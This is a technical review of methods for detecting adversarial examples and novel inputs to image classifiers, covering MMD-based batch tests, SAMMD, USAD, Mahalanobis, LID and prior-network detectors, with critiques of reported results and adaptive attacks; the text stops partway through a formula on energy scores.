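A permutation test determines how large the MMD between two batches must be to reject the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that first computes a, the MMD between the two actual batches. It then pools the images, shuffles them into two new batches, and computes b, the MMD between those. It repeats the shuffling many times and rejects the null hypothesis if a is greater than the 1 − α quantile of the b values, which means greater than 95% of them when α is 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, the assignment of images to batches is arbitrary, so a is equally likely to land anywhere when ranked with the b values.

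There are only three ways to divide the four numbers into two pairs. With the kernel (1 + ab)², the actual division gives 64, and the other two give 32 and 8. The actual division has the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3 and the test can't reject the hypothesis that both batches come from the same distribution. With five numbers in each batch there would be 126 divisions, and the p-value could be as low as 0.008.

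Carlini and Wagner state the test's rule backwards. They write that the null hypothesis should be rejected if a < b, where a is the test statistic for the two original batches and b is the statistic after shuffling images between them. The share of shuffles with a < b is actually the p-value, so a large share is a reason to keep the null hypothesis. Their results use the correct convention, counting a p-value above 0.05 as a failure to detect the attack.

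### The first test and its replication

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues used MMD to look for attacks. They argued that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution than the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. The argument is reasonable for batches and also applies to the interval example, but it doesn't show how many images a test would need.

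They first used sets of 1,000 images to measure how far various changes moved images of handwritten digits from the MNIST training data. Besides MMD, they used the energy distance, a related measure computed directly from distances between images, without a kernel. The first row of the table gives the baseline, the distance between unaltered test and training images.

| Change to the images | MMD | Energy distance |
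|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| Gradient-sign attack, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| Gradient-sign attack, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Saliency-map attack (about 20 pixels changed) | 0.14 | 137.6 |
| Attack on a decision tree (about 1 pixel changed) | 0.1 | 130.7 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Blurring | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.7 |

Attacks that alter every pixel raised both measures, but attacks that alter only a few pixels barely changed them. Blurring and subsampling, which are not attacks, raised the MMD more than any attack did.

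Grosse and colleagues then ran the test with a Gaussian kernel on the pixel values, and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions. On MNIST, confident detection took 50 images for the gradient-sign attack, 100 for the saliency-map attack and 10 for an attack on a linear classifier. The test couldn't reliably detect the decision-tree attack even with 500 images. It passed batches of clean data about 95% of the time, as it should. The gradient-sign attack could change each pixel by up to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost nine times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

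Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. They first checked that the test found no significant difference between two batches of clean images. It also found no significant difference between clean images and 100 attacked MNIST images, or as many as 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. They had not designed the attack to evade the test, so an attacker could have evaded it without knowing about it.

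Perturbation size probably explains much of the difference. A gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.275 can move an MNIST image by an L2 distance of up to 7.7. In other experiments in the same paper, Carlini and Wagner's attack on undefended networks moved MNIST images by an average of 2.05 and CIFAR-10 images by only 0.17. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote acknowledging that optimisation-based attacks can defeat their approach.

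The choice of images may also have made the test less likely to detect the attack. Carlini and Wagner attacked all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set but don't specify which clean images they used for comparison. If these were the same 10,000 photographs before the attack, the two batches would be more alike than two independent clean batches, and a permutation test would almost never reject. Grosse and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their measurements by drawing from 60,000 training images, so an image and its altered copy rarely ended up in the same comparison.

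Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant changes, since the test they ran, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is one of the most powerful for high-dimensional data. That conclusion is fair for MMD, but it doesn't show that adversarial and clean images have the same distribution.

### Three repairs to the test

Gao and colleagues reran the Gaussian test on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, and it failed again. They attributed the failure to a weak kernel and an untuned bandwidth, and added that the permutation test relies on an assumption that attacked images may violate. Their semantic-aware MMD test (SAMMD) addresses all three problems.

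The kernel was weak because it compared raw pixels. Two different photographs are much farther apart than a photograph and its attacked copy, so a perturbation hardly changes the average similarities. SAMMD uses the classifier's features instead:

k(x, y) = [(1 − c)·s(x, y) + c]·q(x, y)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features from the second-to-last layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Keeping c above zero ensures that the MMD is still zero only if the distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues compared several layers of an 18-layer network and found that clean and attacked images differed most in the second-to-last one. This makes sense because the attack is designed to change the network's output, so a tiny change in the pixels has to become large somewhere in the network.

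The repair for the untuned bandwidth is to choose the kernel parameters that give the test the most power. For batches of n images, the power is approximately

Φ(√n·MMD²/σ − r/(√n·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, r is the rejection threshold and σ measures how much the MMD estimate varies from batch to batch (a constant factor is omitted). As n grows, the first term dominates, so the best kernel is the one with the largest ratio of MMD² to σ. Gao and colleagues adjust the parameters by gradient ascent on one part of the two batches and run the test on the other part. Tuning and testing on the same images would exaggerate chance differences and cause false alarms.

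A permutation test assumes that the images are independent of one another, and when they are dependent it rejects at a rate above α. An attacker might create dependence by making four adversarial images from one photograph, or by attacking photographs from the classifier's own training set. Gao and colleagues measured the dependence in both cases with a standard score. It was higher than for clean images, but only by about 2% at a budget of 8/255 and 13% to 14% at 20/255. SAMMD uses the wild bootstrap instead of shuffling the images. It multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random weights that are correlated from one image to the next, so that the simulated values reflect the dependence.

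Dependence between images in a batch makes a test reject too often, so it can't explain why Carlini and Wagner's test rejected too rarely and missed the attacks. It is more of a problem for clean batches. For example, an ordinary permutation test might reject a batch of consecutive frames from a single video, even though none of them is adversarial.

With perturbations of up to 8/255 and sets of 500 images, SAMMD had the highest power of all the tests against each of the six attacks. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack, because the adversarial examples fooled both networks. Tuning the bandwidth and using the wild bootstrap with a pixel kernel helped less than switching to the classifier's features.

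Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), a group that includes one of SAMMD's creators, ran the SAMMD test in *USAD* on batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It detected 16% of attacked batches at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 55% at 2/255 and 99% at 4/255. So a practical test can detect that attacked images differ in distribution from clean ones, at least if the attacker ignores the test and the perturbations aren't too small.

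Gao and colleagues also tried combining MMD with features from two detectors that judge images one at a time, one based on the Mahalanobis distance and one on local intrinsic dimensionality. Both combinations raised alarms on clean batches far more often than the permitted 5%, so the team declared both invalid and dropped them from the other experiments. They explain that these features are sensitive to any perturbation, which is a little puzzling because the clean batches had none. A permutation test on independent images should keep its false alarm rate whatever the features are, so the fault may lie in how the features were calculated for the two batches.

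### How SAMMD did against an adaptive attack

Gao and colleagues argue that SAMMD is hard to attack because the defender tunes the kernel on part of each incoming batch, so the attacker has to produce the images before the final parameters exist. They therefore aimed their adaptive attacks at a simpler version of the test with fixed parameters, then ran the full test on the resulting images.

SAMMD detected all three sets of adversarial images, each made with a different PGD attack. An ordinary attack on the classifier fooled it every time. An attack that only minimised the test statistic fooled the classifier 89.08% of the time, and a joint attack that minimised the statistic while maximising the classifier's loss fooled the classifier 61.34% of the time.

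This shows that SAMMD can withstand an attacker who optimises against a fixed stand-in, and that evading the test interferes with fooling the classifier. But the joint attack seems to have been weak, because it tried to fool the classifier and still did so less often than the attack that only tried to lower the statistic. A well-optimised joint attack should do at least as well, so the 61% probably reflects poor optimisation more than an unavoidable trade-off.

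The experiment also doesn't establish that retuning the kernel protects the test. The classifier is fixed, so the defender tunes only three numbers, c and the two bandwidths. An attacker could minimise the statistic over a range of these values at once, which would make the defender's final choice matter much less. Gao and colleagues didn't try this attack.

### Measuring spread instead of the mean

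SAMMD needs fairly large batches. Zhou and colleagues found that the power of an MMD test on the classifier's features fell from 91% with 100 attacked images to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They argue that the test loses power because MMD mainly compares the averages of two batches after the kernel has mapped the images into a new space, whereas attacks also change how spread out the features are and how they react to noise. Their test, USAD, measures both of these changes.

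The variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of the two batches. The spread of a batch is the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity between images, and VD is the squared difference between the two spreads. In the example with X = {−1, 1} and Y = {−3, 3}, the kernel ab gave an MMD of 0, but the spread is 1 for X and 9 for Y, so the VD is 64.

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how each image's features react to noise. The idea is that adversarial examples tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so their features should be less stable. Zhou and colleagues make 200 copies of each image, add slight random noise to each copy, and record how the features vary together across the copies. They then use the MMD formula to compare these patterns between the two batches. USAD combines VD and PCD into one statistic, with weights that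 account for the correlation between them, and applies a permutation test.

Against PGD with a budget of 4/255, USAD detected every attacked batch of 10 CIFAR-10 images, as did VD by itself, while SAMMD detected 29%. The adaptive attack used PGD with the same budget to maximise the classifier's loss minus the test statistic. The table gives the share of attacked batches that each test detected.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
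|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | Fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VD | Adaptive | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| PCD | Fixed | 49% | 83% | 100% |
| PCD | Adaptive | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| USAD | Fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 82% | 100% | 100% |

VD was the best single statistic against the fixed attack and the worst against the adaptive one, so attackers can apparently control the spread of the features easily. Combining VD with PCD seems to help a lot. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that an adaptive attack can fool the test on small batches but not on larger ones.

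However, the attack in the table was weak. Zhou and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for only five steps, each a fifth of the budget, and used a single fixed weight for the test statistic in the adaptive objective. Kalita and Singh's results showed how much that weight can matter.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's method with 200 steps per image. With batches of 50, USAD detected 44.8% of the attacked batches and PCD 41.5%. PFD, a recent detector that judges images individually, detected none of the images. USAD did better than PFD, which Zhou and colleagues present as a success, but it missed more than half of the batches after catching every batch of the same size in the five-step attack.

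The small size of the perturbations, rather than evasion, may explain some of this drop. The attack moved the images by an average L2 distance of only 0.072, less than half the distance in Carlini and Wagner's original CIFAR-10 experiments. USAD also does poorly against small fixed attacks, catching only 30% of AutoAttack batches at 1/255. Zhou and colleagues don't report how USAD does against the 200-step attack without the evasion term, which would separate the two explanations. Either way, an attacker can fool the classifier with tiny changes and have a better than even chance of getting a batch of 50 past the test.

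In theory, the power of USAD approaches 100% as both batches grow, as long as the attacked images differ at all from clean ones in spread or in their response to noise. The theorem gives no guarantee for batches of a fixed size, where an attacker only has to make the difference small compared with the random variation between batches to evade the test.

### Tests based on diffusion models

In 2023, Shuhai Zhang, Feng Liu and colleagues proposed using diffusion models to detect attacks through the expected perturbation score. Diffusion models are generative networks that learn to remove noise from images. They can estimate a noisy image's score, which is the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable. The detector adds different amounts of noise to an image, averages the scores, and uses MMD to compare the average with those of clean images. It can judge a single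 image because the noisy copies take the place of a batch.

Zhou and colleagues say that this detector doesn't depend on a particular classifier or attack, but is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models. One of the two attacks they cite targets diffusion-based purification, a defence that tries to clean up an image before classifying it. That attack makes their claim plausible, since both defences rely on diffusion models, but it doesn't measure how often the detector fails. They left the detector out of their own experiments because, they say, detectors of single images offer no explicit guarantee on false alarms.

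### Limits of testing batches

A test on a batch doesn't identify which images were attacked. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged this and added an extra output to their classifier to catch individual attacks. Zhou and colleagues can split the USAD statistic into one contribution per image, so a defender can inspect the most suspicious images first. However, the guarantee on false alarms covers only the batch.

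How useful a batch test is depends on the application. Gao and colleagues consider a company that wants to train a model on natural images and needs to check a dataset before using it. The company can reject the whole dataset if it looks suspicious. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an online service could slow down the source of a suspicious batch or send the batch to human reviewers. These options aren't available to a car that has to interpret a single stop sign.

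The false alarm rate applies to each test separately. A service that tests each batch of 50 queries at α = 0.05 will have about one false alarm per 1,000 clean queries. That is far fewer than the 50 produced by a detector that wrongly flags 5% of individual images, though each batch alarm puts 50 images under suspicion.

Batch tests also work poorly if only a few of the images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues mixed PGD images with a budget of 8/255 into clean ones and used a fixed reference batch of 100 clean images. The table gives the share of mixed batches that USAD flagged. A test that couldn't tell adversarial images from clean ones would flag about 5%.

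| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 84% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 27% | 32% | 37% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% | 9% | 9% | 11% |

Even when 10% of the images were adversarial, SAMMD flagged only 3% to 7% of batches, no better than chance. These were fixed attacks with a fairly large perturbation budget, so the detection rates are probably optimistic. In the phishing detector NIST describes, about 2% of the uncertain pages were adversarial, and at that proportion USAD detects almost nothing.

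According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, when the share of attacked images halves, a test needs about four times as much data to keep the same power. The amount of data is measured by nm/(n + m), where n is the size of the reference batch and m the size of the new one. With n = 100, increasing m from 50 to 1,000 raises this number only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100. A defender who wants to detect rare attacks therefore needs many more clean reference images as well as a larger new batch.

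An attacker can exploit this without computing any gradients against the test. Someone who needs only one altered image to get through can hide it among hundreds of ordinary ones, or wait for other users to submit the ordinary ones.

Batch tests also raise alarms for harmless changes, because they test whether two distributions differ, and an attack is only one possible cause of a difference. The blurred and mirrored digits in Grosse and colleagues' measurements are one example. Zhou and colleagues tested VD and PCD on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles CIFAR-10. VD flagged 9.75% of the clean batches and PCD flagged 7.77%, both above the nominal 5%.

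Zhou and colleagues suggest raising the threshold until an acceptable share of these harmless batches passes. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, VD still detected 99.93% of batches attacked by PGD at 4/255, and PCD detected 99.57%. This is sensible if the defender can collect examples of the harmless change in advance. But CIFAR-10.1 is a mild change, and a new camera or a run of night-time photographs might move the features much further. A higher threshold also makes it easier for an adaptive attacker to avoid detection, and Zhou and colleagues tested it only against a fixed attack.

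## Can one detector flag both novel inputs and adversarial examples?

Researchers have also tried to build joint detectors, which judge one image at a time instead of a batch. One detector takes less computation and maintenance than two, and Karunanayake and colleagues also cite the computer security principle that the simplest mechanism is the easiest to secure.

A detector that measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images would flag both novel inputs and adversarial examples if both have features far from the training images' features. A network trained on animals has no obvious reason to give a photograph of a bicycle the same features as an animal. An attack that makes the network classify a panda as a gibbon leaves the picture looking like a panda, so in some layer its features may be an odd mixture that neither pandas nor gibbons produce.

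A detector that looks for unusual features could miss either kind of input. A network is trained only to separate the known classes, so its features may not record what distinguishes a novel object, such as a bicycle, from a known class, such as deer. And an attacker who changes an image's features enough could make them resemble those of real gibbon images.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this idea that works with any trained softmax classifier. They pass the training images through the network and record the features f(x) from the layer before the last. For each class c, they average these features to get a class mean μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around their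 class means and how they vary together. The score of a new image is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to the mean of class c. The maximum selects the nearest class. The detector flags images whose score is too low, meaning they are far from every class.

Suppose a network has only two features, which vary independently around a class mean of (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If the features are Gaussian, about 32% of images in the class differ from the mean by at least 2 in the first feature, but only about 0.006% do in the second.

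Softmax confidence misses this. If we add a second class with its mean at (6, 0) and the same variances, a softmax classifier fitted to the two classes gives the point (0, 2) a probability of 0.989 of belonging to the first class. It gives the same probability to the first class's mean, (0, 0), and to the point (0, 20), whose squared distance is 1,600. This happens because softmax only compares the classes with each other, and any value of the second feature is equally unusual for both.

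Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model with the known result that class probabilities have exactly the softmax form if the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance. They suggest that the features of a softmax network might therefore be Gaussian. The result doesn't imply this, since other feature distributions also produce softmax probabilities.

They have better evidence from an accuracy test, in which they labelled each image with the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10 this was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the network's own softmax output. On ImageNet, with an 18-layer network, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for softmax. The class means and the covariance evidently hold most of the information needed to label familiar images. But the test can't show how well the Gaussian model describes images far from the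 training data, which are the ones a detector has to flag.

Two additions improve the score. The first changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

Lee and colleagues reverse the gradient-sign attack, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class. This helps detection if it shifts familiar images more than novel ones, and in their experiments it did widen the gap between the two.

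The other addition is to use more layers. Lee and colleagues compute separate means, covariances and scores at the end of each block of layers, then take the weighted sum Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), where M_ℓ(x) is the score at layer ℓ and α_ℓ is its weight. Early layers often separated novel images better than the last layer did. They use logistic regression to find the weights that best separate labelled examples of good and bad inputs.

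### What it detected in 2018

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN house numbers. The table gives the share of house numbers that each detector flagged when its threshold was set to accept 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images. ODIN, an earlier detector, divides the logits by a constant to flatten the softmax probabilities and adds a small perturbation to the image.

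| Detector | SVHN images flagged |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 54.5% |
| With the input adjustment | 92.3% |
| With several layers, no input adjustment | 91.5% |
| With both | 96.4% |

The distance alone beat softmax confidence but fell far short of ODIN. The detector's lead comes from the two additions, and Lee and colleagues tuned the settings for both on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. ODIN had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the detector was tuned on examples of the kind of novel input it was supposed to detect.

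The adversarial examples came from four attacks: the gradient-sign attack; the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats it in small steps; DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary; and Carlini and Wagner's attack. All four were fixed and aimed only at the classifier.

The paper's introduction probably mislabels its headline result. It gives the detection rate for Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet as 95.8%, with 95% of clean images accepted, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. The results table lists nearly the same numbers, 95.84% and 82.23%, as AUROCs, and the discussion of the table also treats them as AUROCs. The difference matters because elsewhere in the paper an AUROC of 95.5% goes with a detection rate of 86.2% in one test and 75.8% in another.

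In a supplement, Lee and colleagues tested the detector on images they generated by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to that class. The detector separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs better than the other methods did, and Lee and colleagues concluded that it was robust to attack. That conclusion is too strong, because the objective they give leaves out the input adjustment and because images of noise aren't adversarial examples. An attacker would start from a real photograph and change it only slightly, and adaptive attacks of that kind have since defeated feature-based detectors.

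### What "unified" meant

The word "unified" in the title of Lee and colleagues' paper refers to the method. They refitted the layer weights for each set of novel images and each attack, using examples of that same kind of input. A ResNet tested against three sets of novel images and four attacks therefore had seven sets of weights. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that several joint methods likewise detect both kinds of input in the same way but use different weights or thresholds for each.

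A defender doesn't know in advance which kind of bad input is coming, so they would have to run all seven sets of weights. If each set wrongly flags 5% of clean images and the mistakes are independent, about 30% of clean images would be flagged at least once.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version closer to a true joint detector, tuned only on clean images and gradient-sign attacks. The table compares its AUROC with that of detectors tuned on the same kind of input they were tested on. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

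| Bad inputs | CIFAR-10 network, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-10 network, tuned on gradient-sign only | CIFAR-100 network, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-100 network, tuned on gradient-sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign attack | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| BIM attack | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.910 |
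| SVHN | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| LSUN | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.823 |

The result for the CIFAR-10 network is quite good. Weights fitted to one crude attack also worked on three better attacks and three kinds of novel image, with a large drop in detection only on DeepFool. For the CIFAR-100 network, detection dropped little for the attacks but a lot for the novel images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, the share of SVHN images flagged fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

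Lee and colleagues remark that their Mahalanobis detector, tuned without any novel images, still outperforms ODIN tuned with them, which is true of most of their comparisons but not all. For the CIFAR-100 network, ODIN flagged 62.7% of SVHN images, while the Mahalanobis detector tuned on gradient-sign attacks flagged 41.9%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 86.6% and 75.8%.

The loss in performance suggests that the two kinds of input are unusual in different layers, so weights that suit attacks don't necessarily suit novel images. Even the table's figures somewhat overstate how well a joint detector would work, because AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds, while a working detector has to use one threshold for every input.

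### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Lee and colleagues compared their method on attacks with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a plane. Natural images near a thin manifold should have a low LID, while an image pushed off the manifold should have neighbours in more directions and so a higher LID.

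The estimate uses the distances r₁, r₂, … r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours in a sample of clean images:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as they would be if spaced evenly along a line. The average logarithm is −0.59 and the estimate is 1.7. If the points fill a plane, the distances grow like 1, √2, √3 and 2, every logarithm halves, and the estimate is 3.4. Both estimates are too high, since the true dimensions are 1 and 2, but the error shrinks as k grows. (Lee and colleagues print the formula without the exponent −1, which would give a lower value to data of higher dimension.)

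Their implementation computes an LID score at several layers, using 10 to 90 neighbours from batches of 100 images, and combines the scores with a logistic regression. They train the regression on clean images, attacked images and images with random noise. The noisy images are presumably there to keep the detector from mistaking harmless noise for an attack, which was the weakness of judging images only by their probability.

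LID transferred less well than the Mahalanobis distance. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, LID detected BIM attacks with an AUROC of 0.969 when tuned on them, but 0.558, barely better than guessing, when tuned on gradient-sign attacks. It also did worse than the Mahalanobis detector in every test on novel images. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, LID failed to characterise adversarial examples that came from a different network, which attackers rely on when they can't see a model's weights.

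### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales instead used a prior network, whose output can represent uncertainty about its own predictions. The network produces a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. This distribution has one positive parameter α_c per class, and the sum of these parameters, α₀, is the precision. The predicted probability of class c is α_c/α₀, and a larger α₀ means that the network is more certain about the probabilities themselves.

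With the classes cat, dog and truck, an output of (100, 1, 1) is a confident "cat". Outputs of (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third, so softmax confidence would be the same for both. But (34, 34, 34) indicates high certainty that the three classes are equally likely, as for an ambiguous image. The output (1, 1, 1) is a flat distribution, in which every set of probabilities is equally plausible, as for an image unlike the training data.

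Malinin and Gales separate these cases with mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the classes. The mutual information is about 0.01 for (34, 34, 34) and about 0.27 for (1, 1, 1). A high value means that the possible predictions disagree, which Malinin and Gales interpret as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

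A network needs training images from outside its own classes to learn to give a flat output distribution on novel inputs. The training loss pulls the output towards a sharp distribution around the correct class for familiar images, and towards a flat one for images from another dataset. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the other dataset can be CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

Malinin and Gales argue that this makes attacks harder, because the attacker must change the label while keeping the uncertainty as low as before. In 2018 they reported that even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector found it very difficult to produce a successful adversarial example. Their argument has a gap, though, because training on CIFAR-100 teaches the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar photographs, which lie on the manifold, but not necessarily about familiar photographs that a perturbation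 has moved off it.

They seem to accept this in practice in their later work. It uses a different loss, because the original was hard to train with many classes, and adds adversarial examples to the training data. Karunanayake and colleagues report that the later network has an AUROC of 0.965 on novel images and an attack success rate of 25%. It can flag both kinds of input, but it learned to detect each from separate examples.

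### A p-value for each layer

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector designed to avoid fitting weights to known attacks. For a new image, the detector runs a separate statistical test at each layer. It computes a statistic from the layer's features and compares it with the same statistic for clean images to get a p-value. It then combines the p-values from all the layers into one score. The setup needs only clean data, so the same detector can be used for both novel images and attacks.

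Fisher's method, a classic way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms. Suppose three layers give p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. None would be convincing alone, but if the layers were independent, the combined p-value would be about 0.016. The method can therefore flag an image that is slightly unusual at every layer, which a test on the last layer would miss.

The layers of one network aren't independent, however, because each computes its output from the one before. If three layers carried the same information and each gave a p-value of 0.05, Fisher's method would combine them into 0.006, even though they amount to only one piece of evidence. A defender can correct for this by checking how often the combined score flags clean images and adjusting the threshold.

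A logistic regression tuned on example attacks gives a useless layer almost no weight, while a combination fixed in advance has to include that layer's noise. Whether tuning is the better choice depends on how closely future attacks will resemble the examples.

### Joint detectors in 2025 and 2026

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) proposes MACS, a single score for detecting novel images, adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes. The score is low when the information in the network's internal layers doesn't match its final prediction. The tests use CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, two networks (the convolutional VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and four attacks (BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's). They count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so flagging failed attacks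 doesn't improve a detector's results.

These are still fixed attacks, the same four as in 2018 except that PGD replaces the gradient-sign attack. The comparison also includes the Mahalanobis detector, often called DMD, with a regression fitted to the same attack it then had to detect. Its results varied between attacks in a way that the attacks' strength on softmax confidence didn't explain. The paper attributes this to the data used to fit the regression, and Lee and colleagues' own experiments showed the same dependence.

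Kalita and Singh's consistency score checks whether a network's predicted label stays the same when the image is changed mildly. They recorded the results they expected before testing the score on 14 networks. It detected fixed PGD attacks much better than softmax confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On novel images, it did worse than the Mahalanobis score on SVHN (0.841 against 0.889) and slightly worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 (0.844 against 0.853).

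Two variants did better, each on a different task. Measuring how far the features move under the same mild changes gave AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94 against PGD. Checking consistency under random noise alone gave an AUROC of 0.910 on SVHN, ahead of softmax confidence in 39 of 42 runs. Closely related scores can therefore cover both tasks fairly well, but the best score depends on the task.

Successors to prior networks have a similar tuning problem. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) studies networks that also output a Dirichlet distribution, and measures their ignorance by vacuity, the number of classes divided by α₀. Vacuity is 1 for the output (1, 1, 1) and about 0.03 for (34, 34, 34). A larger training penalty on evidence for wrong classes raises vacuity on attacked images, which helps detection, but the wrong penalty strength can make adversarial training ineffective.

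### Conflicting aims

Using one detector for both is difficult partly because the two kinds of input call for different answers. A perturbed panda still has a correct label, while a bicycle given to an animal classifier has none. Karunanayake and colleagues include this difference in their definition of unified robustness. They require the classifier to give f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ within the budget, and the detector to reject inputs from outside the training distribution. They treat detecting attacked images as a variation on this goal.

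Some methods handle adversarial examples and novel inputs separately within one network. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on PGD-attacked images and also trained it to predict which rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) had been applied to an image. On CIFAR-10, it labelled 50.4% of images correctly under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Its novelty score, which combined the classifier's output with its errors on the rotation task, separated novel images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.962.

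Making a classifier more robust can also weaken a detector that uses its features. Such a detector catches an attack only because a tiny change in the pixels produces a large change in the features, which doesn't happen in a robust classifier. As the classifier becomes more robust, the detector's evidence should fade for attacked images, while a novel input such as a bicycle should remain as foreign as before. A joint detector tuned on an ordinary network may therefore need new weights if the network is made more robust.

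A similar conflict exists without any attacker. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) study systems that must reject both novel images and familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten digits as novel but worse at flagging its own mistakes on familiar images.

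Li and colleagues therefore use two scores with two thresholds, one for novelty and one for the reliability of the label, and accept an image only if it passes both. With the best thresholds, this can't do worse than either score alone, because setting one threshold low enough to pass every image is the same as using only the other score. But that guarantee holds for thresholds chosen with hindsight, and an operator has to choose them beforehand. In their experiments, the novelty score helped a lot when the novel images were very different from the training data and only a little when they were similar.

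An adversarial example of a familiar class is closer to their second kind of failure, since the image belongs to a known class and only the label is wrong. With two scores, an operator could send the bicycle image to a person and try to recover the panda's correct label, for instance by removing the perturbation. An attacker who knows about both scores would try to pass both thresholds.

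## Do detectors built for novel inputs notice adversarial examples?

Joint detectors usually learn from examples of attacks. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors don't, because they were built to flag unfamiliar objects and scenes. Whether an OOD detector notices a fixed attack aimed only at the classifier depends mostly on what the detector's score measures and how confident the attack makes the classifier.

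### Why a confident mistake looks normal

An output-based score uses only the classifier's logits or probabilities. A feature-distance score, such as the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

Softmax confidence is an output-based score. Another common one is the energy, which comes straight from the logits z₁ to z_K:

E(x) = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

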